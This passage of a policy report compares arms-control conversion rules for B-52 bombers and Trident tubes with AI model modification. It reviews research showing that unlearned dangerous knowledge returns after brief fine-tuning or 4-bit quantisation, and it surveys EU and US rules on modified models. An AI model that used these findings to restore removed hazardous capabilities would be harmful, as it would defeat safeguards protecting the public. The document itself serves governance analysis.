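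The first public estimate, from the Air Force, was that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 B-52Hs would cost $4.5 million (Albon, 2024, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million*). That is roughly $150,000 per aircraft, or about 0.03 per cent of the $550 million, in 2010 dollars, that the Air Force once projected for each new B-21 bomber. The comparison is rough because the B-21 is a different aircraft and the prices come from different years, but no plausible adjustment would make the restoration expensive.

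Mark Gunzinger, a former B-52 pilot at the Mitchell Institute, an air-power think tank, thought the job would probably be fairly easy because most of the wiring was likely still in place. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, said it would cost a lot. They may have had different costs in mind. The $4.5 million would presumably not pay for trained crews, secure storage or more nuclear missiles. The Air Force has planned to buy 1,087 of its next nuclear cruise missile. Arming 76 B-52Hs with 20 missiles each would take 1,520, not counting any for the B-21.

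In December 2024, the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025 gave the Air Force permission to make more B-52s capable of nuclear missions. A Senate committee had wanted to direct the Air Force to begin the work, but the final act left the decision to the executive branch and added $4.5 million for the work, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. In June 2025 the head of Air Force Global Strike Command, General Thomas Bussiere, said that his command was ready to add bomber capacity if ordered to, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends* (2025). After the treaty expired, the command told TWZ that it could make the entire B-52 fleet capable of nuclear missions if the President directed it to.

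Neither statement announced that work had begun. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026), updated on 31 July, still lists 46 nuclear-capable B-52s, but that figure comes from a 2022 State Department fact sheet and would not reflect a recent change.

Interest in re-conversion has also spread to the B-1B bomber, which was not part of Russia's 2018 complaint. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill for fiscal year 2027 that would require the Air Force to report on whether it could restore the aircraft's nuclear capability. Mechanics had welded metal sleeves into its attachment points, a more substantial change than capping wires. If restoration proves feasible, it will show that a conversion can go undisputed even if it is reversible.

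### Money for the tubes

There is less evidence on the submarines. In July 2025, U.S. Congress' *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20008* (2025) provided $62 million to convert Ohio-class tubes "to accept additional missiles". If the money is for all 56 tubes, it comes to about $1.1 million each. The Navy could not commit any of it before 1 March 2026, 24 days after New START expired. Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, writing in War on the Rocks, also linked the money to the end of the treaty.

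Reopening every tube would raise the number in use from 280 to 336. At eight warheads per missile, the number START I attributed to the Trident II, the extra 56 missiles could carry 448 warheads. According to TWZ's *What The Sunset Of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, it is unclear how much effort reopening the tubes would take.

Reports differ on whether the Navy has started. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported on 10 February that the Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. It called them ICBMs, which submarines do not carry, so it may have misreported a different change, such as adding warheads to missiles already aboard. In March, Admiral Richard Correll, the head of U.S. Strategic Command, told senators that the existing force had 14 submarines with 20 tubes each (Defense One, 2026). *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*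 (Howard, 2026), an October article by a naval officer, also counts 20 working tubes per submarine. These later, more specific statements suggest that the four sealed tubes on each submarine were still out of use, though neither rules out work in progress.

### What the plans prove

The Air Force's own estimate strongly supports Russia's second premise for the bombers, whose conversion could be reversed cheaply. The $62 million figure suggests that the tubes' conversion could also be reversed, but at a higher cost.

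None of this shows that the United States broke the treaty. Re-conversion was no longer a violation once the treaty had expired, and a plan to reinstall arming equipment in 2026 implies that the equipment was missing until then, as the United States had claimed. The restriction on spending the submarine money before March is also consistent with a plan to wait until the treaty had ended. A crew could have secretly restored a tube or bomber during the years without inspections, but the public evidence does not point to any such case.

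The plans do show why Russia's military planners had to consider the forces that the United States could field soon after the treaty ended, as well as those it could field under the treaty. New START did not count the 30 conventional B-52Hs in service toward its limits. After the treaty, they could carry 600 nuclear cruise missiles, 20 each, if that many existed.

### Three standards in one dispute

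Much of the argument came from treating three standards as one. *Incapable* describes what an item can do now. *Irreversible* describes how much work it would take to restore the item. *Confirmed* describes what the other side has been able to establish about it. An item can meet any of these standards without meeting the others, as two submarine tubes, the second hypothetical, illustrate.

| Standard | Tube without its gas generator, open to inspectors | Tube narrowed with concrete, closed to inspectors |
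|---|---|---|
| Incapable | Yes | Yes |
| Irreversible | No | Largely |
| Confirmed | Yes, while inspections continue | No |

New START clearly required the first standard and did not require the second, but its version of the third was ambiguous. "Can confirm" might mean that the procedure leaves evidence a competent inspector could check, or that the other side must declare itself satisfied. The first reading lets an owner do only the minimum, at its rival's risk, while the second lets the rival veto the conversion. The drafters would have avoided much of the dispute by choosing one reading.

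A treaty that requires conversions to be irreversible should define irreversibility with a measurable threshold. It could require, for instance, that restoring an item take at least a year or cost at least half as much as a new one. The B-52H conversions would have failed such a cost test by a wide margin.

For an AI model, the three standards would be that it fails a test of the dangerous skill, that restoring the skill takes a lot of effort, and that other states can check both. A clause requiring only that a modified model be "incapable" of attacking computer systems would repeat the New START dispute. A developer could show that the model failed every test, and a rival could answer that a day of fine-tuning would restore the skill. The United States argued that inspectors would notice a reversal, which was plausible for 56 tubes on 14 known submarines. That argument is much less plausible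 for a file that somebody can copy and retrain elsewhere, so a treaty on models would need to set a minimum for the effort required to restore the skill.

A treaty that accepts reversible changes also needs a rule for when inspections stop. For example, converted items could start counting again if inspectors have had no access for six months. Under New START, that rule would have returned the converted missile tubes and bombers to the American total during the pandemic, even though neither side was at fault. The drafters would therefore need to set a longer period for interruptions that neither side caused, and a way to decide which interruptions qualify.

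## What does modification remove from a model, and how cheaply can it be restored?

The Air Force has estimated the cost of reversing the B-52H conversions. Researchers have made similar measurements on AI models by removing some knowledge from a model, training the model further, and recording how much training it takes to restore that knowledge.

As a formula, recovery cost is

r = C(restore) ÷ C(build)

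Both quantities count only computation, and C(restore) is the least that any method needs to bring the capability back to the base model's level. Someone may always find a method that needs less than the known ones, so a published value of r is only an upper limit. The ratio leaves out data and skilled labour, which can cost more than the computation. It also assumes that the person restoring the capability has only the modified model, since anyone who kept the base model can go back to it without further computation.

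### Biology in a small model

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried several ways of leaving them without knowledge of biology. They measured the lack of knowledge by how badly each model predicted biology articles that were not in its training data. Then they trained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on the full dataset.

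A model that had gone through a standard unlearning method after its training needed 13 million tokens of biology, or 26 million tokens in all. The network was the same size throughout, so each token cost about the same computation in both kinds of training, and the ratio of tokens gives the ratio of costs:

r = 26 million ÷ 3.7 billion ≈ 0.7 per cent.

Another model was trained without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment. It needed 92 million tokens of biology and 184 million tokens in total, which makes r about 5 per cent. If the original training went through the dataset more than once, both percentages are too high.

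The 5 per cent is roughly what it takes to teach biology to a model trained on very little of it. Biology made up 3.7 per cent of the dataset, or about 137 million tokens, so that model needed two-thirds as much biology text as an ordinary model is trained on in a single pass. A narrow subject takes up a small part of a model's training, and relearning it will normally take a small amount of training too. A treaty that required an r of 50 per cent, which might be reasonable for a bomber, would therefore reject almost any conversion that removed a single skill.

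The amount of training needed to teach the skill to a similar model that never had it is probably a fairer standard. By that standard, the unlearned model scored 13 ÷ 92, or about 14 per cent, so most of its biology knowledge was still there in some form.

### Pruning

Models tolerate a lot of pruning and then fail suddenly. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) removed whole layers from several families of model and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Scores stayed almost flat until the share of layers removed reached a critical point, then dropped to the level of guessing. That point was 45 to 55 per cent for the Llama-2 models, 35 per cent for Mistral 7B, 25 per cent for Phi-2 and 20 per cent for the Qwen models. A treaty rule that required the same percentage of layers to be removed from every model would therefore reduce some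 models to guessing while barely lowering the scores of others.

The decline is sometimes more gradual, as with the method in *COMPACT* (2025), which narrows layers and drops rare tokens from the vocabulary. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports scores on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. After brief retraining, its best method scored 60.5 with a quarter of the layers removed, 42.2 with half removed and 12.2 with three-quarters removed. When a quarter were removed, the choice of layers barely mattered because retraining evened out the differences, and even a random choice was competitive.

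Retraining can repair much of the damage that modification does to a model. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes cutting a model with 15 billion weights down to 8 billion and to 4 billion, then retraining the smaller models on less than 3 per cent of the original training data. They scored up to 16 per cent higher on MMLU than models of the same size trained from scratch. The retraining cost at most a few per cent of what it cost to build the large model.

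None of this pruning targeted a particular skill. Pruning can be more selective in a *mixture of experts*, a network with many subnetworks, called experts, that uses only a few of them for each token. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (2026) removed half the experts from two such models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, choosing which to keep with programming in mind. The main test detected no decline in the models' coding, and nearly all the damage was to other abilities.

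This result is awkward for a treaty concerned with attacks on computer systems, because such attacks depend heavily on programming. Someone could discard half of a covered model and keep the ability that brought it under the treaty. Much deeper cuts do damage programming as well. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) describes a 122-billion-weight model that kept only 64 of the 256 experts in each layer, and identifies this kind of deep pruning as the point where models break. The pruned model's replies could get stuck in loops, and one of the remedies tested was to stop such a reply and try again.

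An engineer could also try the reverse, removing the experts that matter most for a dangerous skill and keeping the others. This might work, since the programming result suggests that different experts matter for different abilities. But in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, light fine-tuning recovered about half of what aggressive pruning had lost, so a low score straight after pruning would be weak evidence that the skill was gone for good. The same researchers found that a broken model can score better than an intact one on *perplexity*, a common measure of how well a model predicts text. An examiner would have to test the skill itself, before and after retraining.

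### Quantisation

Quantisation usually weakens all of a model's abilities slightly. In tests on versions of Llama-2-7B reported in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), 8-bit models generally stayed close to full precision and 4-bit models did clearly worse. Quantisation still compares well with pruning as a way to save memory. In *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruning did better only when the memory budget would have required quantisation below 3 bits per weight. Quantisation is poorly suited to removing one particular skill because it rounds all the weights in much the same way.

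Quantisation can, however, restore removed knowledge. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The unlearned models retained on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost, and 83 per cent after 4-bit quantisation.

This happens because of rounding. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. Simple 4-bit quantisation divides this by 8 and rounds every weight in the group to the nearest multiple of the result, 0.1. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.613 to 0.619, both values become 0.6 and the change disappears. With 8 bits the steps are only 0.00625 wide, so the old weight becomes 0.6125, the new one becomes 0.61875, and the change remains. Developers who want to protect a model's other abilities keep the changes from unlearning small,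 which makes rounding more likely to erase them.

Later work confirmed the problem and partly fixed it. *QUAIL* (2026) reports recovery of more than 80 per cent in some settings. With standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9 per cent of the weights fell into the same 4-bit step before and after unlearning. The paper proposes a method that forces weight changes large enough to survive quantisation. *KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method whose effect mostly persisted at 8 and 4 bits, and *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes another that reduced the recovery. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), one of four measures of remembered material rose by about nine points after 4-bit quantisation but stayed below the score of a model retrained without that material.

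A developer who knows about the problem can therefore probably avoid it, but a company that downloads an unlearned model and compresses it to run on a cheaper computer may restore the skill without intending to or noticing. Restoring the skill this way takes no training, so r is practically zero. If a treaty required testing modified models only at full precision, the tests would miss this.

### Unlearning

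Further training is a much stronger test of unlearning than quantisation is. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used three methods to make Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights, unlearn sets of facts. They considered only unlearning that reduced accuracy on other questions by no more than 5 per cent. After further training on 628 questions, accuracy on unlearned facts that those questions did not mention returned to at least 88 per cent of its level before unlearning.

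The training had not retaught those facts, so they must still have been in the weights. The 88 per cent figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. If the original model had scored 70 per cent, the retrained one would have scored 61.6, and the share of knowledge restored would have been (61.6 − 25) ÷ (70 − 25), or about 81 per cent. Even so, 628 questions are a negligible amount of training for a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

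Newer methods are not much harder to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review published in August 2026, reports that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo the best unlearning methods, including those designed to resist it. A step is one update of the weights, and an ordinary training run takes many thousands of steps.

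Fine-tuning can undo a safeguard even when that isn't its purpose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested *circuit breaking*, a method applied after training that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It rapidly lost its effect after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to those subjects.

There is also some evidence that r for unlearning shrinks as models grow. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained models of four sizes on text containing little medicine, then also applied a standard unlearning method to them. It measured how many tokens from PubMed, a database of medical research, each model needed to predict medical text as well as a model trained on everything. The smallest, with 113 million weights, needed 0.17 million tokens, and the largest, with about a billion, needed 0.15 million. But the largest had originally been trained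 on about nine times as much text, so r fell from roughly 0.008 per cent to 0.0007 per cent. The evidence is limited to four sizes and one subject, but if the pattern continues, reversing unlearning in the largest models will take extremely little training relative to what was needed to build them.

### Removal during training

Developers get better results when they intervene during training. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents that contained terms associated with biological threats. Their stronger filter removed 8 to 9.4 per cent of the documents, depending on the stage of training. A version with a second check added less than 1 per cent to the computation. The filtered models did badly on questions about dangerous biology and showed no apparent loss in unrelated subjects.

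The researchers then fine-tuned these models on 305 million tokens of text on the removed subjects. The models resisted the fine-tuning for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected only after training. The fine-tuning amounted to about 0.055 per cent of the original training, so r was above that figure for the methods they tried. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much in absolute terms. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at a few dollars per chip-hour.

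They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle. The texts and questions they used had cost their makers more than $200,000, and a collection with truly dangerous information would be harder to assemble. If a treaty counted only the cost of computation in r, it would miss most of what might stop a small group, although a government with its own biologists would hardly notice the expense of the data.

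The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak by current standards, and the tests consisted of factual questions, not laboratory work. Filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering seems to work for knowledge from a small set of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as producing abusive text.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites the tenfold advantage as a reason to study training data selection further. However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, tested the same models and concluded that filtering may have contributed little or nothing to their resistance. A treaty body should therefore be cautious about a high r based on one set of attacks, because failed attacks show only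 that those methods need more resources than the researchers used.

Shilov and colleagues tried to get the benefits of filtering without identifying every unwanted document. They reserved a small part of the network for biology, arranged the training so that articles labelled as biology changed only that part, and set that part to zero when training ended. The resulting model was as hard to restore as the strictly filtered one, and restoring it took 92 million tokens of biology. The method required about 5 or 6 per cent more training. They call the result a proof of concept because the models were small.

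The method produces two models from one training run, one with the biology part and one without. The developer can reattach that part in moments unless it has deleted every copy, so removing it is like cutting a bomber at an assembly joint, which New START did not allow. For an outsider who has only the model without the biology part, r is about 5 per cent.

Glarou and Jaggi went further than filtering by regularly adding steps throughout training that made their models worse at predicting medical text. Their largest model then needed 2.09 million PubMed tokens to catch up, compared with 0.10 million for a model that had only been filtered. A model can thus be made harder to teach than one that has never been trained on the subject. The advantage over filtering grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest, though the largest model used slightly different settings.

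The table compares these results. Its token counts for restoration include the unrelated text in the mixture that Shilov and colleagues used.

| Experiment | Weights | How the knowledge was kept out or removed | Tokens to restore | Tokens to build | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Unlearning after training | 26 million | 3.7 billion | 0.7% |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Strict filtering, or a reserved part set to zero | 184 million | 3.7 billion | 5% |
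| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Filtering | Not restored after 305 million | 550 billion | Above 0.055% for the methods tried |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Filtering | 0.10 million | About 21 billion | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Filtering and suppression | 2.09 million | About 21 billion | 0.01% |

The values of r for filtering differ by a factor of about 10,000, which is far too large a gap for filter quality to explain. The main reason is probably the choice of test. Shilov and colleagues tested on Wikipedia articles about biology, and the model they were trying to match had been trained on a lot of that kind of text. Glarou and Jaggi tested on medical research papers, but the model they were trying to match had learned medicine from educational web pages. Brief fine-tuning on PubMed text teaches a model the style of medical papers as well as some medicine,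 and learning the style is enough to improve its predictions. On medical exam questions, their suppressed model still scored lower than the filtered one after about 16 million tokens of fine-tuning, long after its predictions of PubMed text had caught up.

A recovery cost therefore means little without the test used to measure it. A treaty that set a minimum r would also have to specify the test, the score that counts as restored, and how hard the examiners must try.

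### Distilling into a new network

In *distillation*, a new model called the student learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this technique to show why unlearning is easy to reverse.

Researchers trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were practically identical, even on Korean text. When both models were then taught Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. But a third model, which started from random weights and was also trained to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

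Two models can thus behave alike in every test and still take very different amounts of effort to restore. The United States and Russia disagreed over the same distinction, between "incapable" and "irreversible", in the case of the Trident tubes. An examiner can learn whether a model is incapable by questioning it, but has to try retraining it to learn anything about r.

Lee and colleagues used the finding to develop a removal method. They first unlearned the unwanted skill in the ordinary way, then partly scrambled the model's weights, then trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. More scrambling made the removal more durable but required more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the skill was as hard to restore as in a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60 to 80 per cent of the computation that such retraining would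 need, and required labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data.

The method has had only a limited trial on a more realistic model, Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights. It made dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking harder to restore, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on MMLU. Other methods had a similar trade-off on this model. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, because the text they used amounted to only 0.015 per cent of the original corpus.

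A crew can cut through a bomber's fuselage quickly, but rebuilding it is very expensive. With models, the cheap methods of removal are also cheap to reverse, and making a removal about as durable as filtering has so far cost more than half as much as training a new model. A developer who already plans to distil a model into a cheaper version could add the unlearning step at little extra cost. Other developers would have a strong incentive to use a cheap method and claim that it was enough.

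### Adding a capability

Modification can also give a model abilities that its base model lacked. The filtering experiments are evidence of this too, since restoring knowledge to a model that never had it means teaching it something new. Shilov and colleagues used about 5 per cent of the original computation to bring their strictly filtered model up to an ordinary model's level in biology. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up on medical text after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

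O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" around them. A fine-tuned model may therefore seem to have gained a skill that the base model already had but seldom used. The amount of training required helps to distinguish such a skill from a new one.

Developers now also rely heavily on *reinforcement learning* after the initial training. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The experiments described above restored knowledge by training on text, so their recovery costs do not apply to reinforcement learning.

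Reinforcement learning differs mainly in the data it needs, which is tasks with checkable answers rather than documents that contain the knowledge. The shortage of good texts that might slow down somebody interested in dangerous biology would therefore matter much less for breaking into computers, where a program can check whether an attempt has worked. The amount of computation is also harder to predict, because much of it goes into the attempts themselves and the developer chooses how long the run lasts.

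It is often unclear how much of the improvement from such training is new ability and how much is more reliable use of what the base model could already do. This matters less for deciding what a treaty should cover than it does for science, because a model that breaks into a system in ninety of a hundred attempts is a greater threat than one that succeeds once, whatever the reason for the difference. A treaty that ignored further training below some share of the original computation would take a considerable risk, particularly for skills that a program can score.

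### Bolts, cuts and changes without a counterpart

Unlearning by fine-tuning most closely resembles the US Navy's conversion of its Trident tubes. Both put a capability out of use but leave most of what it needs in place, so a modest amount of work can restore it. If anything, unlearning is less safe, because unlike the tube conversion, it can be reversed by accident.

Filtering and distillation into a new network are closest to cutting the fuselage, because restoring the skill means rebuilding the missing part. Even so, the best measured r was about 5 per cent, and the filtered models could still use information supplied to them. Filtering also happens before there is a finished model to convert, so it is not strictly a conversion. A filtered model is more like the CFE Treaty's look-alikes, most of which were built without room for an infantry squad.

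Pruning does not fit either description well. Deep pruning wrecks a model about as thoroughly as cutting up a tank wrecks the tank, though retraining can repair part of the damage. Selective pruning can do the opposite of conversion, keeping the capabilities that conversion is meant to remove and stripping out the rest.

Quantisation, which shrinks a model so that it needs less memory, can restore what unlearning removed. This has no real counterpart among weapons, because making a B-52H easier to store would not give it back its arming switch. A stranger also could not add a capability to somebody else's bomber, as anyone can to a model whose weights are public.

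## How do existing laws and treaty drafts treat a modified model?

Existing AI laws address up to three questions about a modified model: whether the law covers it, whether it counts as a new model, and who is responsible for it. The START treaties hardly needed to address responsibility, because a converted bomber still belonged to the same air force. An AI model can pass through many companies, each of which changes it a little, so much of the detail in existing laws concerns who is responsible.

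### The European one-third rule

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a *general-purpose AI model*. The provider is roughly the company that develops a model able to do many kinds of task and first supplies it on the European market. It must document the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses *systemic risk*, and the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

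The Act acknowledges that modifying a model can produce a new one, but it does not specify when the modifier becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) do. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, although they do not bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

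The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large initial training run. It treats every version that the original provider derives from that run as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. In its online answers to companies, the Commission explains that it does this because nobody can yet draw a good line between changes that matter and changes that do not.

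This resembles the CFE Treaty's rule that all versions of a listed tank were deemed to be that tank. In the EU, however, the rule can work in the owner's favour. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that a version released today may also get the later deadline if it derives from an old enough training run.

A company that modifies another company's model, by contrast, becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

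The 70-billion-weight model from the first section took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens uses 1/5,000 of that. A modifier would have to train the model on five trillion more tokens to reach the threshold.

Some modifiers do not know how much computation went into the original and cannot estimate it. The Commission gives them a fixed threshold instead:

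- a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, if the original model has systemic risk;
- a third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², if it does not. The Commission normally treats a model that generates language or images as general-purpose once its training has taken more than 10²³ FLOP.

The fallback is usually much stricter than the main rule. The 70-billion-weight model falls below the systemic-risk threshold, so a modifier who did not know its training compute would become a provider after training it on about 79 billion tokens instead of five trillion. If a company keeps its training compute secret, its customers can therefore acquire legal duties much sooner. Like START I's rule attributing warheads to empty silos, the fallback is more likely to cover too much than too little.

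### Why a third?

The Commission did not want everyone who modifies a model to become a new provider. It relied on an EU guide to product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its original performance, purpose or type. It chose to measure such changes by computation because this figure combines a model's size with the amount of training, and companies can estimate it fairly easily.

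It made the threshold a fraction so that modifiers of large and small models would receive equal treatment. The reason is clear from the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. If fine-tuning updates a model with P weights on D₂ tokens, and the original training used D₁ tokens, the ratio is

6PD₂ ÷ 6PD₁ = D₂ ÷ D₁.

The number of weights cancels out, so a modifier in effect becomes a provider if it used more than a third as much training text as the original developer. Model size therefore makes no difference, but the rule can still treat the same amount of work differently. Suppose a company fine-tunes two models of the same size on a trillion tokens each. It becomes a provider of the model originally trained on two trillion tokens, but not of the one trained on 15 trillion.

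The Commission expects a modification above the threshold to change the model enough to matter to regulators and to businesses that build on it. It also expects the modifier to have used a lot of data, which raises copyright questions. For models with systemic risk, it also says the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk. None of these arguments justifies setting the threshold at one-third specifically, and the Commission describes the figure only as an indicative criterion.

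The Commission also concedes that few modifications may currently reach the threshold. The rule is meant mainly for a future in which companies use much more computation to modify models, and the Commission may revise it.

### Who answers below the threshold?

A modifier that exceeds the threshold must document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models.

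A modifier below the threshold is not a provider, but the original provider may not know about the change. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that the Act does not settle who is responsible for a modified model's compliance, and recommends that companies settle this in their contracts. A contract can divide the compliance work between two companies that know each other, but it is much less useful when a stranger has downloaded the weights.

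It can even be unclear who modified the model. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service without giving them the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually, and control of the weights may be an important factor. A customer who supplies the training examples might therefore not legally be the modifier.

The one-third test applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final text makes explicit that the original provider can never create a new model by crossing the one-third threshold. Doubling the computation in a model would therefore create a new model only if an outsider did it.

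The AI Act has a separate rule for *AI systems*, the finished products that companies build around models. Some uses of a system, such as screening job applicants, count as high-risk. According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a study by the European think tank CERRE, somebody whose modification makes a system high-risk may become its new provider. Changing the system's purpose can be enough, even with little or no further training. START II's rule on reoriented bombers also depended on use, but it removed bombers from the treaty's limits, whereas a change of use under the AI Act can bring a system under stricter rules.

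### What changed in 2026

The one-third rule seems not to have changed so far this year. The Commission's online answers repeated it in the spring. In July the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which postponed several duties for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the package, lists no change to the rule on modifiers.

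Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

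### Derivatives in California

California nearly adopted a fuller rule in 2024. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* passed both houses of the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

The bill also defined a "covered model derivative", which included an unmodified copy of a covered model, a copy modified after training by means other than fine-tuning, and a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The National Law Review explained at the time that fine-tuning above that amount, at a cost of more than $10 million, produced a new covered model.

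The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model or a derivative of it if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original developer would therefore have had to consider small modifications in advance, while a company that made a very large modification would have become responsible for the result as its own model.

The bill was clearer than the European guidelines on all three questions. It was also closer to the CFE Treaty, because a copy counted as a derivative simply because it was made from the original model. A pruned or quantised copy of a covered model would have been a derivative regardless of how much of the model's ability it kept.

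The fine-tuning threshold was a fixed amount of computation, so as models grew, a smaller relative change would have been enough to create a new model. The threshold equalled 30 per cent of the computation used to train a model that had just reached 10²⁶ operations, close to the European fraction, but only 3 per cent for a model trained with 10²⁷.

### Adding later training to the total

A law with a compute threshold also needs to specify whether later training counts towards it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that it did not specify how to treat fine-tuning. A developer could have stopped its first training run just below the threshold, continued training the model under the name of fine-tuning, and claimed it had nothing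 to report. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The same paper concludes that fine-tuning probably counts towards the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations, because a recital in the AI Act includes it in the "cumulative" total.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later applies. A developer must also publish a new transparency report when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

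Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then modifies it four times, using 3 × 10²⁴ each time. Each modification adds only about 3 per cent to the original training, but the total reaches 1.02 × 10²⁶, so the fourth brings the model under SB 53. Counting the total works well for repeated small changes by one developer. It works less well when four companies make one change each, because each company might not regard the others' training as its own.

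New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Distillation can transfer abilities to a new model that takes far less computation to train, so a threshold based only on training computation would miss many distilled models. The state later amended the act, largely to bring it into line with California's law.

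Export controls apply when a model crosses a border. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights and seems to have allowed a limited amount of further training of them. In May 2025 the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

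### Limiting the act of training

A treaty can also regulate further training instead of the model that results. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and limit *post-training*, the further training of an existing model, to 10²³ FLOP.

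The separate limit matters because somebody could make an existing model more dangerous without training a new one. The 70-billion-weight model already took more than six times the computation that the draft would allow for a new model. The limit would permit fine-tuning it on about 240 billion tokens, or 1.6 per cent of its original training. This is far stricter than the European threshold, but it still allows hundreds of times more fine-tuning than most of the previous section's attempts to restore removed knowledge needed.

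| Rule | How it treats a modified model | When a change has new consequences | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, change by the original provider | As the same model | Never as a new model | Original provider |
| EU, change by somebody else | As a new model only after a significant change | More than a third of the original compute | Above the threshold, the modifier; below it, unclear |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | As a derivative of the covered model | Fine-tuning above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | Original developer; above the threshold, the modifier |
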